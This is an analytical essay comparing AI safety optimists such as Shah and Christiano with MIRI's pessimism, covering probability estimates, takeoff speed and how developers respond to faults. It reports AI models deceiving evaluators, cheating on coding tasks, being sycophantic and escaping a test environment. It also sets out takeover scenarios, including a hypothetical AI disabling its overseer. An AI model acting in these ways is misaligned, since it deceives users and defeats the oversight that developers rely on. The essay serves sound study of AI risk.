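Shah's estimates limit how likely he could have thought a sudden jump was. He gave a 90% chance of a good outcome, and a 70% chance of disaster if there was a jump. If both numbers concern the same outcome under the same conditions, the chance of a jump can be at most 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%, and that assumes gradual takeoff carries no risk. If gradual takeoff carried a 5% risk, the chance of a jump would be about 8%. Shah first answered "80 to 90%", and starting from 80% doubles the maximum to about 29%. So his optimism was compatible with a real chance of the scenario he most feared. He said he endorsed the 70% even less than his other numbers, because he didn't know what such a world would look like.

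Christiano put the odds that there is a non-trivial alignment problem at two to one, or 2/3. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve it on paper in advance. If that chance applies when there is a problem, the probability of a problem without a paper solution is at most 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. To bring 44% down to 10%, the other ways he saw to avoid a bad outcome (trial and error, restraint, and the chance that unaligned AI is tolerable) would have to cut it by just over three quarters.

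However, the 44% probability of failure and the 10% loss of expected value are directly comparable only if failure destroys everything of value. If failure destroyed half, a 20% chance of it would produce the 10% loss, and the remaining safeguards would only have to cut the probability from 44% to 20%. So if he was right that unaligned AI might be tolerable, trial and error and restraint would not have to reduce the risk as much to reach his 10% figure.

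Christiano guessed that a very good understanding of alignment might lower the loss from 10% to 5% of the future's expected value. He thought one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement, which is 5% / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000 of the future's expected value. He later described the whole effort as a thousand people working full-time for 20 years, so the estimate is for a large part of a career. It could be too low for someone who joins early and does the most useful work first, and far too high if the problem proves intractable. He called the result a good deal, and even such a small share can justify a career for someone who gives the far future as much weight as he did.

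### Is "optimist" the right word?

Given that calculation, "optimist" is an awkward label, because a person can expect a good outcome and still think that preventing a bad one is among the most valuable things to do. A commenter, MichaelA, raised this on the Effective Altruism Forum four days after Bergal published her post. He called it a "minor quibble" about language and accepted that the researchers were optimistic compared with MIRI. But he thought "optimist" and "safety by default" could lead people who hadn't read the interviews closely to conclude that the danger was too small for anyone else to worry about. He thought the post could prevent this by mentioning that some of the researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 1%.

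He borrowed a comparison from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means people may die of it.

Another reader objected to the claim that Shah's 90% was "unusually large", arguing that a 10% chance of catastrophe is high enough to draw people into AI safety, so 90% might be ordinary among those who work in it. The reader worried that newcomers would become more pessimistic simply because they believed respected researchers were. Someone else answered that the claim matched their impression from private conversations, at least in the San Francisco Bay Area, but neither had survey data.

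MichaelA's criticism is fair, although Bergal did sometimes qualify "optimistic". She wrote "relatively optimistic" in her first sentence and "relative optimism" when introducing two of her takeaways, but elsewhere she wrote "the optimism view" and "optimistic researchers". Since the post gave no probabilities, readers couldn't tell how optimistic the researchers were. "Safety by default" is more misleading for Gleave, who gave only a 20–30% chance of the problem being solved by default.

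Calling the interviewees optimists also obscures their differences over the value of safety work. Even Hanson, the most doubtful about its timing, held that some people should always be working on a future problem, though he said a hundred people thinking abstractly about what might go wrong with AI would probably be enough.

### Later figures

People in AI now usually state such guesses as "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the term as a person's rough estimate of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, and adds that nobody can determine the odds scientifically. Christiano's later figures show that the term does not solve the comparability problem.

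In *My views on “doom”* (27 April 2023), Christiano distinguished outcomes that people tend to conflate. He used "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that humans failed to build ones that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
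| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% other deaths; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

His p(doom) could thus be 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the definition. He said readers should treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

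These numbers don't show that Christiano had become more pessimistic since 2019. His 10% covered only failures to align the AI that humans build, because he thought aligning the next generation would mostly be that AI's job. The closest later figure is therefore his 15% probability of a takeover, and he said a takeover might not even lead to a terrible future. If a takeover reduced the future's value by two-thirds on average, a 15% chance of one would mean an expected loss of 10%, the same as his 2019 figure.

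In the discussion under his post, Christiano estimated that the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build would rise from 15% to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one. He warned that "no effort" was not a fully coherent assumption. It is also more extreme than the assumption behind safety by default, which allows for ordinary developers trying to make their products safe. Still, the increase suggests that much of his optimism depended on people responding to the danger.

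In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview from early 2023, Hanania reports that Hanson later put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1%. But Hanson also predicted that artificial life would eventually take over the Earth, and that its future rulers would probably not be very similar to present-day humans. The 1% covers only one route to disaster, so someone who counts that future as a catastrophe could not take it as Hanson's total estimate of the danger.

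Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, discussed the question again with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025. He called catastrophic misalignment plausible but did not expect it by default, and he put no percentage on it. Wiblin said that most people in AI safety, unlike Shah, think AI will probably end up with catastrophically different goals unless people make a massive effort. Shah gave a median estimate of four to five years for how long developers will be able to monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, but this forecast covers only one safety method and can't be used to update his earlier 90% estimate.

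## What divides these optimists from the pessimists, and which way does the evidence point?

Bergal's two cruxes were whether human-level AI will arrive gradually, and whether developers will fix the causes of faults or apply surface patches and redeploy. MIRI has since published its own case, which partly matches her impression of MIRI's views but differs from her account of what the two sides disagree about.

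AI Impacts listed five differences between Shah and MIRI, including Bergal's two cruxes. Shah also doubted that every sufficiently powerful AI would look like an expected utility maximizer, a system that always picks the action with the best average result by some fixed measure. He had less faith than MIRI in precise formal accounts of intelligence and in proofs that an AI system is safe.

### MIRI's own case

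According to *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its views, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They expect AI to pass quickly through the human range, because computer hardware is much faster than neurons and developers can enlarge a system by adding chips. In Go, for example, programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Bergal was right that MIRI expects fast progress, but its case does not require a discontinuous takeoff.

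MIRI's reason for taking little comfort from gradual progress is clearest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the book and its online supplement at length. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into "Before" and "After". Before, AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, so people survive their mistakes. After, AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers have to perfect their methods Before, but the methods have to work After, in conditions where nobody could safely test them.

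Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good theory of how AI systems think might let researchers predict how the systems' behaviour would change once they had real power, but nobody would have tested that theory under those conditions either.

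So even if Hanson is right that AI advances in many small steps, MIRI could still be right that one of those steps is unlike the rest.

### Has progress been gradual?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, and in spring 2020 it reported on nearly forty trends, including the span of bridges and the power of explosives. It found ten events, among them the first nuclear weapons, that each delivered more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. Large jumps therefore happen, but rarely. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that computer science has also advanced mostly in small steps. He thought a huge algorithmic leap just as AI reaches human level would be an extra coincidence, which needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky thought that bridges are poor evidence about AI, and that nobody could have predicted the first aeroplane by studying earlier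 vehicles.

More recent data on AI itself favour Shulman. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Shah told Wiblin about, combined many tests into one scale of ability for models released since 2020. The researchers built the scale without using release dates, but when they plotted the scores against those dates, the points lay close to a straight line. This is good evidence against a large jump in those years. We can learn little from it about the speed of progress, because the scale's units are arbitrary.

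A better measure of speed is how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. One contributor to *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher who disagrees with the book, cited data from the independent evaluator METR showing that this length roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, AI would go from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks in about two years and eight months. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

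The optimists were therefore right about the shape of progress, but some were badly wrong about its timing. Hanson had put human-level AI a century or more away, and Davis would have been surprised to see it within 50 years. By June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, was telling Reed (2026) that superintelligence could arrive in two or three years, though it might take 10 to 20. Gleave has suggested that fully autonomous AI able to outcompete people might not arrive until around 2040, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, but that is still much earlier than Davis or Hanson expected. Shah's 2019 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI within two decades is much closer to these recent forecasts.

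Smooth progress may also be less useful to the people living through it than it appears on a graph. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky argues that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to measure, even if it didn't at the time.

Shah made a more damaging concession when he told Wiblin that a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. He thinks an unexpected leap in capability is unlikely. But his 2019 argument needed weak systems to show the faults of strong ones, and smooth growth in capability does not guarantee that if behaviour can change suddenly.

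### Would gradual progress make the last step safer?

The alignment researcher in the LessWrong discussion accepted that AI will eventually be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but thought the Bob analogy left out most of the steps leading up to that point. He expected many Bobs. One will do an intern's work, a later one will manage a team, and another may run a real town and then a province. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. He found it more plausible that people would have many chances to notice the danger and miss them all.

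He described the problem as a sequence in which developers solve problems A₁ to Aₙ and then have to generalise to Aₙ₊₁, which is only slightly harder. His critics replied that the last problem is a different kind of problem, because only then does a system gain by betraying its developers. They also said the earlier systems don't have to be skilled liars, since a system might not consider taking over while it has no chance of success, and its monitors would then have nothing to find.

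Another contributor answered MIRI with the example of a machine built in America and shipped to Australia. The machine usually works there because the new conditions don't differ in ways that matter to it. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats new conditions as proof of failure, but it does not show that AI will be like the machine. An AI that wants something its developers don't want has a reason to behave differently once it can win. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI system among three questions the book leaves open.

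The critics also conceded that gradual progress makes failed takeover attempts more likely, and that these would be very informative. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might still try if it expected stronger rivals to replace it.

Some estimates suggest that the extra time in a gradual takeoff would greatly reduce the risk. A commenter on *The Problem* thought that three years of work on near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. Shah's 2019 figures, 70% for disaster after a sudden jump and about 10% overall, imply an even larger effect. But a threefold reduction from MIRI's 90% still leaves 30%, so gradual takeoff can explain much of Shah's optimism and still not be enough to make a MIRI researcher optimistic.

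### Do developers fix causes?

Shah and Christiano told the interviewers that their views could change if they learned how institutions handle such problems, either from history or by watching them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some history in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers concluded that a worn wire near a leaky coolant line had probably started it and that the cabin's pure oxygen had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, its developer instead retrains it until the bad behaviour is rare.

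Bergal's impression was that MIRI blamed incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares mention incentives to play down bad news, but their main complaint is that nobody can find and fix the faults in an AI as NASA did with the Apollo 1 spacecraft after the fire, because developers produce these systems through training and don't understand the result. Better incentives alone would not fix that.

Cases from the past few years show both problems. At DeepMind in about 2022, Irving worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that mostly answered factual questions. Its developers had trained it fairly successfully not to say racist things. Irving told Reed that when they then trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. The team noticed, and little harm was done because Sparrow was a research project. But their first fix had worked only for the kind of conversation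 they had trained on, even though nobody had been careless or under commercial pressure.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 is a better case for the optimists. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because users in trials liked it. Within days of the public complaints, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It then identified a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a likely contributor and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. These steps went beyond a surface patch, though they required little sacrifice from OpenAI. But OpenAI had found only what made the sycophancy worse, not its underlying cause, and Yudkowsky and Soares could still call it an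 ongoing problem that August.

A more serious failure followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* recounts that OpenAI admitted models had escaped from their test environment. By then the agents had already reached another organisation's systems, so the incident is weak support for the hope that developers will catch such faults while they are harmless.

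Shah's description of his own employer may be the most useful evidence, because he is an optimist with inside knowledge. He told Wiblin that Google DeepMind has to produce a single Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change that improves safety can have unexpected effects on the other requirements. The company therefore makes only a few safety changes at a time. When a problem appears after release, it mostly adjusts filters around the model instead of changing the model. Shah recommends that outsiders think of AI companies as apathetic about safety, since even people who care are busy.

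A filter around an unchanged model is close to a pure surface patch. It can still be the right response, because it quickly protects users while developers work on something better. But in 2019 Shah hoped that people would learn from failures and "not just hack around" them, and so far developers have done a good deal of both learning and hacking around. On this crux, their record is closer to what Bergal took MIRI to expect than to what Shah hoped, though technical difficulty explains as much of it as bad incentives do.

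### Which warning signs have appeared?

Christiano and Gleave between them named deceptive AI, inner optimizers and a race between the United States and China as developments that would worry them. According to Bergal (2019), Christiano would watch for deception and track how AI systems respond to simple oversight.

AI models have shown deceptive behavior. MIRI cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model hid its secret instructions from its evaluators and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie. Yudkowsky and Soares add cases in which models cheated on coding problems or pretended to share their developers' aims. The United States and China are also plainly rivals, although Irving thinks an agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially.

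The evidence on inner optimizers is harder to judge. MIRI points out that newer models plan further ahead and pursue tasks more tenaciously, which it takes as a sign of goal-directed behaviour. Shah told Wiblin that most of the reported scheming doesn't resemble what he fears, a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. Some of it looks to him like a model playing a science fiction villain. In other cases the model was protecting values its developers had trained into it.

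Shah expects training to produce a different fault. Developers reward models for results over a week at most, so he thinks a badly trained model will learn to grab reward within that time, whereas a plan to take over the world would take much longer.

He accepts that safety methods developed on AI that cannot take over must also work on AI that can, and that an AI might behave well until it is able to take over. But he thinks people can start working now on the underlying difficulties, such as how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. He gives little weight to the good behaviour of current models, because they don't yet pose the problems that first worried him. He would change his mind considerably if a model were caught planting a security hole so that it could copy itself out of the company.

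Irving gives the best reply to Shah, although he was not answering him directly. He told Reed that the companies' plans might work, but that he expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes better than its human supervisors, and all the existing evidence comes from before that shift. He learned from Sparrow not to assume that good behaviour in one setting will carry over to another. If an attempt to build a more capable model fails, developers get a weak model and can try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may leave no second attempt.

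Christiano had proposed a way to study this shift before it happens. In December 2022 he debated Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI alignment company that later published the exchange. Christiano imagined a small experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats. The AI would behave well until it was clever enough to disable the overseer, then do so on its first attempt. This would reproduce MIRI's Before and After in a setting where researchers could test remedies. He thought such a result would convince the leading companies. He expected concern to delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad scenario.

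Alfour doubted that laboratory results would persuade anyone, and expected an AI in the real world to wait until it could win. Christiano listed weaknesses in his own proposal. He said people might see the danger but be unable to fix it, or deception might arise without a small-scale version to study. Training that relies on human judges might also work well up to human level and fail only beyond it, which is much like Irving's worry.

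Both sides can cite the evidence on deception in their favour. Deception became visible while models were still too weak to do great harm, as Shah predicted, but it has persisted through years of effort to remove it. One pessimist in the LessWrong discussion said their expectations would change if models almost never failed safety tests they were able to pass, or if humans fully understood GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Another warned against relying on test results, because developers who aim to push a failure rate towards zero will see each fall as progress, even if training has only taught the model to hide the fault.

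### The call for engagement

Bergal's third takeaway calls for more engagement, and her notes to it show that the interviewees wanted different things from that engagement. Hanson complained that people who worry about AI would rush to answer a careless remark by someone famous, and he suggested that Bergal seek funding for an event where the two sides could meet. Gleave wanted researchers to converge on similar probabilities and then divide up the work, though he doubted that people could stay motivated on projects they thought unpromising. Shah thought MIRI could in principle change his mind by stating its reasons. Christiano wondered who could explain the optimistic view well enough to debate MIRI.

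Something close to Hanson's event took place in writing in late 2021, when Yudkowsky and Soares discussed AI risk at length with Christiano, Shah, the researcher Richard Ngo and others. Hanson did not take part. The series ended in early 2022 with an open discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), where much of the argument was about how to think about the future. One participant admired Yudkowsky for reasoning from a "mainline", a single coherent account of what will probably happen. Christiano replied that he considers a broad range of possible futures and distrusts neat stories that fit everything. Shah could not see why anyone would treat a mainline as an ideal for something so uncertain.

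A critic asked Shah to describe one hopeful future to Yudkowsky in full detail, because almost nobody on the optimistic side had visibly tried to. Another participant explained that working through one concrete future can show whether a person's hopes are compatible, much as finding one example that meets a set of mathematical conditions shows that the conditions are consistent. Shah agreed that this technique was very useful.

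The conversations also produced a testable disagreement. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, someone who was undecided between their views beforehand should now favour his by about two to one. This is modest evidence, and it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics rather than whether anyone can align the resulting systems.

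In 2019 Shah had no clear picture of MIRI's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. By December 2025 he had studied Yudkowsky's case in some depth and accepted it as an argument that misaligned goals are plausible, but he still did not see how Yudkowsky got from plausible to extremely likely. He told Wiblin he would rather not debate it on the programme, because whenever he argues against one part of that worldview, another part seems to supply a different answer.
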